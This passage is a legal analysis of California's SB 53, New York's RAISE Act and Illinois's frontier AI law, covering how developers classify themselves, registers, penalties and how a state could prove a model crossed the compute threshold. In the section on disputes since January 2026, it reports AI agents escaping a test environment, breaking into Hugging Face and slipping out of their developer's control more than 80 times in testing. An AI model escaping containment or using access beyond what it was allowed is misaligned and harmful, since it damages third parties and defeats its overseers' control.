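CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a history of the bill, includes an earlier version that would have let the attorney general periodically update the definition of a foundation model and required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed both provisions to address opposition, according to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The attorney general could have used the removed power only to change the definition for every company, not to designate a particular one.

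### How a developer's status becomes visible

Outsiders have to infer that a developer considers itself covered from the documents it produces.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Continuously, with a yearly review | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
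| Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public records requests |
| Notice of whistleblower rights | All frontier developers | On permanent display, or yearly in writing | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |

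A published framework is only weak evidence that a company considers itself covered. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and a company below the threshold may publish one to reassure customers. A developer can also include its transparency report in a system card, the longer document that many companies publish with a new model. Unless a company refers to the Act, readers may not be able to tell whether a document is legally required or voluntary.

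The confidential filings are better evidence, but the public can't see them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about critical safety incidents. Readers may learn how many incidents the office reviewed, but not which companies reported them.

A smaller frontier developer might leave no public trace. It must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and sharing the model with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. If the company uses the model only internally and has no critical safety incident, it must do little more than tell the relevant employees about their rights.

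Those employees may therefore be the best source of information about an undeclared model. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe occurred. The whistleblower provisions cover catastrophic risks from any foundation model, so they can also report such risks from the developer's smaller models.

### Who can enforce the Act, and against whom

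Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large frontier developer can incur a penalty in four ways:

- failing to publish or submit a required document;
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement;
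- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to follow its own framework.

Suppose a large frontier developer wrongly concludes that it isn't covered. Over a year, it releases two models without transparency reports and publishes no framework. The maximum penalty for those three missing documents is $3 million. If it also assessed the risks of using its models internally but failed to send the state four quarterly summaries, the maximum rises to $7 million. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.35% of revenue, while the maximum fine in the EU is 3% of turnover. The Act doesn't specify whether each day of delay is a separate violation, which could make the total much higher.

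A developer that honestly but wrongly concludes the Act doesn't cover it has no complete defence. The Act protects good-faith false statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, but it doesn't similarly protect a developer that fails to publish a document. Good faith could still reduce the penalty, because a court has to consider the severity of the violation.

#### Smaller frontier developers

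Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them. The company in the revenue example earns $4 billion in 2027, yet it could release its model that year without a transparency report and owe no civil penalty under the Act.

The attorney general may be able to sue these companies under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices and provides for injunctions and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts have long allowed prosecutors to base cases under this law on violations of other statutes. A small developer could object that the Legislature deliberately exempted it from penalties, and the attorney general could reply that SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under existing law. The attorney general's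 argument seems stronger, but no court appears to have decided the point.

Employees can also sue a frontier developer of any size if it retaliates against them for a protected disclosure. To use the Act's special protections, an employee would have to show that the employer is a frontier developer. The first court ruling on whether the Act covers a company might therefore come in an employment case, without any investigation by the attorney general.

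### Disputes since January 2026

Three public controversies have tested the Act or exposed its limits since it took effect, but none depended on whether the Act covered the developer.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the Act when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its own framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project said this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. If so, OpenAI failed to follow its framework, which violates the Act.

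OpenAI replied that the framework requires those safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before releasing the model.

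The dispute was about compliance with SB 53. OpenAI did not claim to be outside the law and said it was confident that it complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty over the model appears to be public.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident did not trigger the Act's reporting rules. Most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that injures nobody and causes limited damage falls outside them. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk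 and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

The Act already covered OpenAI but did not require the company to report this kind of event. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the Act, called the gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the Act to serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that could compromise another company's confidential information. The legislative session was in its final days, and it was unclear whether such a change could pass in time.

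#### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

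The attorney general can bring both claims without proving how much compute a developer used or that it meets the $500 million revenue test. The claims could therefore apply to a developer that SB 53 doesn't cover, but usually only after its conduct has caused harm or misled people. They don't give the state advance notice of a new model.

The investigation also illustrates how hard it can be to obtain a developer's records. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, although it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If a prominent company can contest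 a request this far, an attorney general trying to find out whether the law covers a little-known company may face a longer fight.

### The case for self-classification

The developer is best placed to count the operations used to train its model, because it planned the training run, paid for the chips and has the logs. An official who made the first decision on whether the model is covered would mostly be checking the company's figures. That decision would add little for a model that clearly exceeds or falls short of 10^26 operations.

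Self-classification is also quick and cheap. A company with good records can apply the definitions in an afternoon, and the state doesn't need the specialist staff that designation requires. Officials avoid the politically awkward choice of which companies to designate.

A fixed rule is more predictable than the EU's criteria for designation. This helps start-ups most, because they have fewer lawyers and less money to spend on precautions. In Fortune (2026), a critic of extending the Act to models in development argued that compliance costs could create a regulatory "moat" protecting large companies from smaller competitors.

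*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that the Act relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules. This approach makes sense when companies understand the technology much better than officials do, but it depends on the state knowing which companies to check.

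### Silence from a developer

A developer that files and publishes nothing may be below the compute threshold, mistaken about its total training compute, or hiding a covered model. It may also be a smaller frontier developer with nothing to publish yet. The attorney general has to investigate each company to find out which is true.

The penalties do little to discourage a developer from staying silent. Suppose compliance would cost the developer in the earlier example $4 million a year. If it assesses no internal risks, and so has no quarterly summaries to send, the maximum penalty for its three missing documents is $3 million. Based on that penalty alone, staying silent is cheaper even if the attorney general is certain to find out. Damage to its reputation and the risk of claims under other laws may matter more, particularly to a company that sells to banks or governments.

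Defenders of the Act can reply that the largest developers are too prominent to hide. OpenAI's disputes support this, since the company never denied that the Act covered it. But the reply will weaken if more models cross the threshold over time, a possibility that Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) raises, because the companies that train them may be less well known. The absence of public coverage disputes so far also doesn't show that every silent company applied the threshold correctly.

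California could reduce the problem while still letting developers classify themselves first. For example, it could require every company that uses more than 5 × 10^25 operations on a foundation model to report its total. A company at 9.6 × 10^25 would then have to give a figure that officials could question, and a company that wanted to hide its model would have to lie or not file. New York and Illinois have registers, but they don't require this report either.

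### Recommendations on new definitions

The Act directs the Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. Besides comparing other laws' thresholds and consulting the public, the department must consider three practical questions:

- Can a company tell before it trains or deploys a model whether the Act will cover it?
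- How complicated is it to determine coverage?
- Can anyone other than the developer verify the answer?

Training compute does well on the first question but badly on the third, because outsiders don't have the developer's logs. Tests of a model's abilities do badly on the first and well on the third. Revenue is easy to verify for a company that publishes audited accounts, but most start-ups don't. The department may therefore have to recommend a combination of measures or accept that one of these aims will be met less well.

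The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, and no recommendation appears to be public as of early December. In August, the entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no completed report. If the Legislature adopts a recommendation during its 2027 session, the new definitions would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028.

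## New York and Illinois: developers must put themselves on a register

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will each have an official list of the companies that consider themselves covered, which California does not. Both states require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and require an agency to publish a list of the companies that have filed. Developers still apply the compute and revenue tests to themselves, and the definitions are nearly the same as California's. But a covered company that doesn't file breaks a specific duty, and the agency can fine it after a hearing. That hearing is the closest any of the three state laws comes to an official decision on coverage.

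### What a large frontier developer must file in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original RAISE Act on condition that legislators pass agreed changes, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. She later signed those changes as Senate bill S8828, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Assembly's version, A9449, which the New York State Senate also posts, has the same wording.

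Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires large frontier developers to register. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the supervisor's costs. The supervisor is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator.

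The statement must identify:

- the developer and every name it does business under;
- its principal place of business and its offices in New York;
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone who holds 5% or more now or held that much in the past five years, and for a listed company only holders of 50% or more;
- three contact people, one of whom answers official enquiries.

None of this measures compute, but the ownership details could help DIGIT apply the revenue test, which counts affiliates' revenue. Suppose an investor controls two companies that have trained frontier models, one with revenue of $700 million and the other with $20 million. The smaller company is also a large frontier developer because the two are under common control. If only the larger one files, its list of owners gives DIGIT a reason to ask what else the investor controls.

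DIGIT can also ask for more, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". It could require each filer to report the total compute used to train each of its models. That would help it find more frontier models at registered companies, but a company that estimates its largest model at 9.7 × 10^25 operations would not file.

The Act gives DIGIT no test to apply and no power to refuse a developer, although the ban on operating without a statement resembles a licensing rule. A company can release its model the same day it files. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the reported information changes materially.

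The Act also has no grace period for a company that has just become large. If a frontier developer has $494 million in revenue by 24 December 2027 and takes in another $8 million in the last week of the year, it needs a statement on file on 1 January 2028, before it has closed its accounts. A company that close to the threshold would do better to file in December, even though low revenue in the final week could make the filing unnecessary.

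The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, whereas California's law does not specify what connection to the state brings a model under it. The Act therefore covers a Texas company that sells New Yorkers access to its model, but not one that trains and uses its model only in Texas. It exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and academic AI research by accredited colleges and universities in the state.

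### From compute cost to revenue

The version that Hochul signed in December 2025 measured developers by what they spent on computing. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. A model made by distillation also qualified if its developer had spent more than $5 million on computing. A large developer was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models.

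The amendment removed the cost tests and the distillation rule. Frontier models now depend on the count of operations alone, and large frontier developers on revenue above $500 million. Three invented companies illustrate the effect:

| Company | December 2025 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $90 million in revenue that spent $300 million on a model of 2 × 10^26 operations | Large developer | Frontier developer only; need not register |
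| Software group with $40 billion in revenue that trained a model of 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $80 million | Outside the Act | Large frontier developer; must register |
| Company with $3 billion in revenue that spent $200 million on a model of 3 × 10^26 operations, then $8 million distilling it into a smaller one of 5 × 10^24 | Large developer; both models covered | Large frontier developer; only the bigger model covered |

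The start-up is the most troubling of the three. Investors can fund a very capable model long before the company earns much. The old test would have put that company under the Act's main duties, but the new one does not until its revenue grows. However, the cost of 10^26 operations falls as chips improve, so a fixed test of $100 million would have exempted more companies every year.

Revenue is also easier for an outsider to check than computing costs. Those costs depend on whether a company rents or owns its chips and on how it divides spending between training and other uses, which only the company knows. Every listed company publishes its annual revenue. DIGIT could list the companies that train foundation models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and write to those that have not registered. It would still have to establish how much compute each of them had used.

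New York dropped the distillation rule, so it has nothing like the European Commission's power to designate a small model that performs as well as the leading models.

### Whether the hearing decides coverage

If a company doesn't file a statement, DIGIT may fine it $1,000 for each day of the failure and collect any assessments it owes (its share of the office's costs). The same daily fine applies to a company that doesn't correct false information in its statement. DIGIT must give notice and hold a hearing first.

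To fine a company for not filing, the office must find that the company had a duty to file. This requires finding that the company met the compute and revenue tests and that the model has a sufficient connection with New York. The resulting order therefore amounts to an official decision that the law covers that company.

But this power is much weaker than designation under the EU's Article 52. DIGIT can use it only against a company that has allegedly already broken the duty to file, while the Commission can designate a model whose provider has done nothing wrong. DIGIT also can't use it on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model is. The order requires the company to pay but doesn't change its legal status, because if the office is right, the company already had these duties. It also doesn't add the company to the public register, which lists only developers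 that have filed. And because the revenue test is based on the preceding year, a finding about 2027 doesn't settle whether the company is a large frontier developer in 2028.

The RAISE Act doesn't specify how the hearing should run, so New York's general rules on administrative procedure would fill most of the gaps. They normally put the burden of proof on the agency that starts the case. The company can then ask a state court to check whether the agency got the law right and had substantial evidence for its findings. New York courts can also treat facts an agency decided after a full and fair hearing as settled in later litigation. If DIGIT found that a company's model had crossed the threshold, the attorney general might not have to prove it again when suing for larger penalties, which gives the company good reason to fight a small fine.

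The same general rules let anyone petition a New York agency, before any dispute arises, for a declaratory ruling on whether a statute the agency enforces applies to them, although the agency may decline. A developer unsure whether to count the computing used to train another company's base model could describe its own training and ask. Few developers are likely to do so, because a petition would draw the regulator's attention when they could otherwise rely on a memorandum from their own lawyers. But a ruling on the base-model question would help every company that fine-tunes someone else's model.

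The fine is too small to make a large company file. Suppose a company should have registered on 1 January 2027 and DIGIT issues its order on 1 March 2028. The company is 425 days late, so at $1,000 a day it owes $425,000, or about 0.02% of annual revenue for a company with $2 billion in revenue. If its annual assessment would have been $1 million, the company saves that amount by not registering for a year, but if caught it owes the assessment plus a $365,000 penalty. Considering only this penalty, not registering is cheaper unless the company thinks it has at least a 73% chance of being caught.

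#### The undefined "large frontier model"

The penalty clause applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement. The Act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model", a term that appears only in this clause.

The sensible reading is a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer, because only those companies have a duty to file. A company contesting a fine could argue that the word "large" must add something, so the clause covers only unusually big frontier models, and nobody has defined how big. American courts often read penalty clauses narrowly, which favours the company. But they also avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect, and a penalty for an undefined category could never apply to anyone. The state would probably win this argument, after some delay.

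The words "any person" create the opposite problem, because they could cover a New York hospital that runs another company's frontier model on its own servers. The hospital "operates" the model and has filed nothing. It should not be fined, because the clause refers to a disclosure "as required by this section" and the section requires none from a hospital. The clause also mentions activity "in part" in New York, whereas the ban covers activity "in whole or in part". Read literally, the clause would not fine a company that did everything inside the state, but a court is unlikely to accept that reading.

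DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the Act, and a one-sentence definition of "large frontier model" would remove most of these arguments. Illinois needs one too, because its penalty clause also uses the term without defining it.

### The attorney general's larger penalties

New York's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer on grounds that closely match California's, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

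A company that wrongly thinks it isn't covered could owe much more in New York because of the higher figure for repeat violations. In the California example, seven missing documents carried a maximum penalty of $7 million. In New York, the maximum could be $1 million for the first document plus $3 million for each of the other six, or $19 million. This assumes that the higher figure applies to every missing document after the first, even in a single lawsuit. The company would argue that a "subsequent violation" must follow an earlier finding against it, and the Act doesn't settle the point.

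A company that fails to file a disclosure statement may also face these penalties. The attorney general can sue over a document that a developer had to publish or "transmit", and filing a statement with DIGIT transmits it. The daily fine also applies "in addition to any other penalty" under the Act. If this reading is right, the company in the earlier calculation risks another $1 million, and not filing would be cheaper only if the company put its chance of being caught below about 42%.

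The December 2025 text was much harsher, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* shows that it also expressly allowed courts to grant injunctive or declaratory relief for some violations. The amended clause provides only for monetary penalties. An attorney general who wants a judge to order a company to register, or to declare that it broke the Act, will therefore need another statute. The obvious candidate is New York's Executive Law, which allows suits over repeated illegal acts in business, and the RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law.

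### New York's preparations by December 2026

In September, Hochul appointed Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was DIGIT's first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the law, and more were due to join. DIGIT opened the registration portal on 10 November.

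A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced the enforcement unit, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which Cristy Phillips will lead. It was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will also assist the attorney general's other investigators, so it will have to divide its time between coverage disputes and other work.

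Under the department's guidance, companies must file their quarterly summaries of risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. If the first reporting period is the first quarter of 2027, the first summary is due on 30 April. DIGIT can easily use these deadlines to check whether registered companies have filed, but it has no equivalent check on companies that haven't registered. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state may act against companies that don't register, but that a spokeswoman gave no details of how.

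As of early December, no regulations under the Act, completed filings or lists of filers appear to be public. The duty begins in less than a month, but the definition of "large frontier model", how costs will be divided among companies and the details of the hearing are still undecided.

### The Illinois version

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Illinois State Association of Counties, *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its registration section closely follows New York's, including the contents of the disclosure statement, and takes effect on the same day. The two laws differ mainly in who administers registration and in the provisions around it.

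| | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the register | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Renewal | Every two years | Every year |
| Cost to each filer | A pro rata share of the office's operating expenses | A pro rata share of the agency's estimated costs, plus any past deficit; generally nonrefundable |
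| Fine for not filing | $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing | The same |
| Attorney general's penalties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
| Who receives incident reports | DIGIT, which may pass them on | The agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the Act itself | None | Yes |
| Exemption for university research | Yes | None |

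Illinois therefore divides decisions about coverage between two authorities. The agency decides whether a company should have registered, because it holds the hearing and imposes the daily fine. Only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties, and would have to show that the same company is a large frontier developer. The agency and the attorney general could reach different conclusions, and the Act has no procedure for reconciling them. They see some of the same evidence, because a frontier developer must send its incident reports to both. Illinois chose an emergency-management agency, as California did, while New York chose a regulator that already examines companies and charges them for it. The Illinois agency will probably depend more on the attorney general's lawyers.

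California and New York define a frontier developer to include anyone who has begun training and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. Illinois also differs here, because it omits "intends to use" and covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using computing power above the threshold. A company partway through a run planned to exceed the threshold, with 3 × 10^25 operations completed, could argue that it needn't register yet. The state could reply that "initiates" must refer to the planned total, because no model has used 10^26 operations when its training begins. The state's reading is better, but California's wording would have avoided the question.

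### What an Illinois auditor would check

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. For a company that first qualifies on 1 January 2029, the requirement would start on 1 April. The Act requires the company to "retain" an auditor from that date but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

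The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

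The audit covers compliance with one section of the Act, which contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, send quarterly risk summaries and avoid false statements. The duty to register is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company has filed a statement. The auditor also doesn't have to give an opinion on whether the company is a large frontier developer, which the company has already accepted by the time it hires an auditor.

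But an auditor may still have to check whether individual models are covered. Suppose a company registers because of a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, treats its second model, at 9.5 × 10^25, as outside the Act, and publishes a transparency report only for the first. The auditor needs to know which models are frontier models to judge whether the company has issued every report it owes. An auditor who accepts the company's own list will miss any mistake in it, such as a compute total for the second model that leaves out reinforcement learning, which the compute records might show. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and checking that a list is complete is a normal part of auditing. But the audit requirement doesn't mention compute, and the company chooses and pays the auditor, so a thorough check isn't guaranteed.

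The audit has no effect on a company that has never registered. The agency will receive no report from that company, just as it will receive none from the thousands of companies that train no frontier models.

### Who would notice a developer that never files

As in California, employees are the most likely to report that a developer has failed to register. The Illinois Act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the agency or the attorney general that their employer has violated the Act, which includes failing to register. They can use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Engineers who know the compute total may not be covered, because they run the cluster and don't assess risks, but the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies to them. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely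 on the state's labour law.

Registered companies share the cost of running each register, so they have a modest financial motive to point out a competitor that hasn't registered. If DIGIT cost $5 million a year and five companies paid equal shares, each would owe $1 million, and a sixth filer would save each of them about $167,000. The Acts don't define "pro rata", so the shares might be based on revenue instead. These amounts are tiny for companies of this size, but an industry lawyer reading the public list could easily notice a missing rival and would have a legitimate reason to mention it.

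The states could also compare their lists with documents that companies publish elsewhere. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company whose website presents its framework as the one California's law requires has in effect accepted that it is a large frontier developer. Its absence from New York's list would then need an explanation, unless it keeps the model out of New York, which would be hard for a widely available chatbot. One official could make this comparison in a day, but it wouldn't catch a company that has stayed silent in all three states.

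Members of the public in New York can also report suspected critical safety incidents to DIGIT, and a report about an unregistered company's model could lead to questions about its size. Infobae reports that the state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. The centre's tests might reveal that an obscure company's model performs as well as those of registered developers. That would suggest a training run above 10^26 operations, but an efficient developer could get the same results with fewer, and the state might still have to prove the count in court.

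### A list of filers and a list of covered models

The New York and Illinois lists will differ from the EU's. Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish its list, but it does not appear to have done so yet.

| | New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| What the list names | Developers | Models |
| How an entry gets there | The developer files a statement | The model has systemic risk under the Act, through notification or designation |
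| Can the authority add an entry against the company's wishes? | No | Yes |
| What an entry shows | The company considers itself a large frontier developer | The extra safety duties apply to the model |
| Companies with revenue below $500 million | Have no duty to file | Included if their model qualifies |
| Information the authority must leave out | Contact details | Trade secrets and other confidential information |

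The state and EU lists can therefore be wrong in different ways. A cautious company with a model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations might register in New York to avoid any risk of a fine. The Act does not require DIGIT to check whether the company needed to register, so its name would appear beside those of companies with clear legal duties. The Commission would not list a model merely because its provider sent a notice, since the model would still have to meet the conditions for classification. If a model is missing from the EU list, the Commission could have overlooked it or could be protecting an unreleased model. A developer's absence from a state list is as hard to interpret as a developer's silence in California.

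Naming developers also gives readers less information than naming models. Suppose a registered company sells a large model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and a smaller one trained with 2 × 10^25. A New York bank that buys the smaller model will find the supplier on the state's list and may assume that the product comes with a published risk assessment. The state's transparency duties apply only to the large model, so the bank would have to check whether the smaller one has a transparency report. A complete EU list would name both models, because both exceed 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider had successfully contested one of them.

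The state lists are easier to publish because neither agency has to classify developers first. DIGIT can copy names from its portal in January 2027, while the Commission has to be ready to defend each entry on its list. If the large developers file on time, New York could publish a list of companies before the EU publishes a list of models, even though the EU's duties began 17 months earlier.

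## How a state attorney general could prove that a developer crossed the compute threshold

The registers in New York and Illinois will list only the companies that file. If a developer concludes that the law doesn't cover it and the state disagrees, the attorney general has to prove in court that it does, mostly from records that the developer made and keeps. The main difficulty is getting those documents when the model is far above the threshold, but when it is close, a difference of a few percentage points in one engineering estimate can decide the case.

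### What the state has to prove

An attorney general who sues a silent developer for civil penalties has to establish five things:

| What the state must prove | Where the developer is likely to resist |
|---|---|
| The model is a foundation model | Models trained on one kind of data, such as protein structures |
| Its training took more than 10^26 operations, or the developer intended it to | Totals near the threshold, and runs that stopped early |
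| The developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Private companies, and groups in which several owners share control |
| The model has a link to the state | Models that a company uses only internally, somewhere else |
| The developer broke a duty, for example by publishing no framework | Rarely, because anyone can look at its website |

The standard of proof in all three states is the ordinary civil one, a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a fact is more likely than not true. *California SB 53* (2025) includes this standard only in its whistleblower retaliation rules, but California's Evidence Code applies it to civil cases unless another law sets a different one. In *People v. First Federal Credit Corporation* (2002), a California appeals court applied it to civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

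In principle, the state proves its case on compute if the evidence shows a 55% chance that the total was above 10^26 operations, but a court will want to know how the state arrived at that figure. An estimate based on the developer's own records can persuade a judge even if it is slightly uncertain, but the judge may keep the jury from hearing one based on guesses.

### Demanding documents before a lawsuit

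None of the three frontier AI laws gives the attorney general a special power to demand records, so each state has to rely on its general law.

#### California

California's attorney general has the strongest investigative powers. Government Code section 11180 lets the attorney general, as head of the Department of Justice, investigate violations of any law. Section 11181 allows subpoenas for documents and witnesses, as well as written questions. If a company refuses to comply, section 11187 lets the department ask a court to order it to.

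The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). The attorney general was investigating whether makers of concrete blocks had broken competition law, and one of them, Rocklite, ignored a subpoena for 15 months of records. The court held that the attorney general can demand records without first filing charges or opening a formal hearing. The demand only has to be one the department is authorised to make, reasonably relevant and not too indefinite. The court compared this power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

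On that reasoning, the attorney general could ask every company known to rent very large computing clusters for its training compute totals, without first suspecting any of them. But a procedural mistake can defeat such a demand. In *Brovelli*, the court annulled the contempt order against Rocklite and its officers because the state had handed the papers to a sales manager and an office manager without the notice that the law required.

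The state can also obtain evidence for the revenue test this way. In the California Court of Appeal's *State Water Resources Control Board v. Baldwin & Sons, Inc* (2020), a water regulator wanted financial statements, loan agreements and documents showing how a group of property companies were related. The court ordered the companies to produce them before the regulator had filed any complaint. An attorney general could use similar documents to add up affiliates' revenue. The trial court refused to order the companies to produce tax returns, and the regulator didn't contest that on appeal.

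A contested demand can also be slow. In this case, the regulator served its first subpoenas in June 2016. It received thousands of pages, but they left the relationships between the companies unclear, so it served more. The two sides negotiated for seven months before the regulator went to court. The trial court suspended its own order during the appeal, which ended in January 2020, more than three and a half years after the first subpoenas.

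A delay of that length could bar a claim under SB 53, because California's general time limit for suits over penalties owed to the state is one year and SB 53 doesn't set a longer one. The attorney general could ask the company to agree to pause that period, or argue that a failure to publish a framework is a violation that continues until the company publishes one. Claims under the Unfair Competition Law have a four-year limit.

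#### New York

New York's attorney general can subpoena records under the Executive Law when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in business. Releasing two models without transparency reports would probably qualify. If the developer asks a court to cancel the subpoena, the state has to show that it has authority, that the records are relevant, and that the inquiry has some factual basis.

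The last requirement makes New York's power narrower than California's. The attorney general probably couldn't write to every company with a large cluster just to check whether it had crossed the threshold. But the required basis is modest, and an employee's tip, an unusually capable model or a boast about the size of a training run should be enough.

#### Illinois

Illinois's attorney general has the weakest position. The state's Consumer Fraud Act allows subpoenas and questioning under oath, but only for practices the Act prohibits, such as deceiving customers. A company that quietly misclassified its model may not have deceived anyone. The attorney general could look for a public claim that the company complies with all AI safety laws, which would be false if the Illinois Act covers the company. Otherwise, the state may have to sue before it can demand evidence.

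The yearly audit reports won't help, because a company that denies coverage won't have commissioned one.

The attorneys general of Illinois and New York could get evidence from California, where Section 11181 lets investigators share it with a prosecutor in another state who is responsible for investigating the same unlawful activity and agrees to keep it confidential. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the three states' threshold definitions as materially identical, so a compute total obtained in California would usually prove the same fact in the other two.

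#### Trade secrets

A developer will probably object that the numbers of chips, parameters and training tokens are trade secrets, because a competitor could use them to work out how efficiently the company trains its models. The objection is reasonable, but the state can usually still get the records, with limits on who may see them.

The companies in the Baldwin case raised a similar objection on privacy grounds. The court approved a protective order that kept the material out of the administrative record and away from public records requests. California also makes it a misdemeanour for officials to reveal what they learn from an investigative subpoena. In a trial over compute, the judge could seal the exhibits and let only lawyers and experts see the figures.

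The attorney general can start by asking the developer only for the compute total and the method used to calculate it, which the EU already asks for. That information would settle many cases without disclosing the model's design.

### Counting the operations

The state laws set a compute threshold but no method for calculating how much compute a model used. The annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines gives the most detailed official method and describes two ways to estimate compute. The annex has no legal force in an American court, but an expert could cite it as evidence of accepted practice.

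#### From the hardware

The hardware-based approach multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

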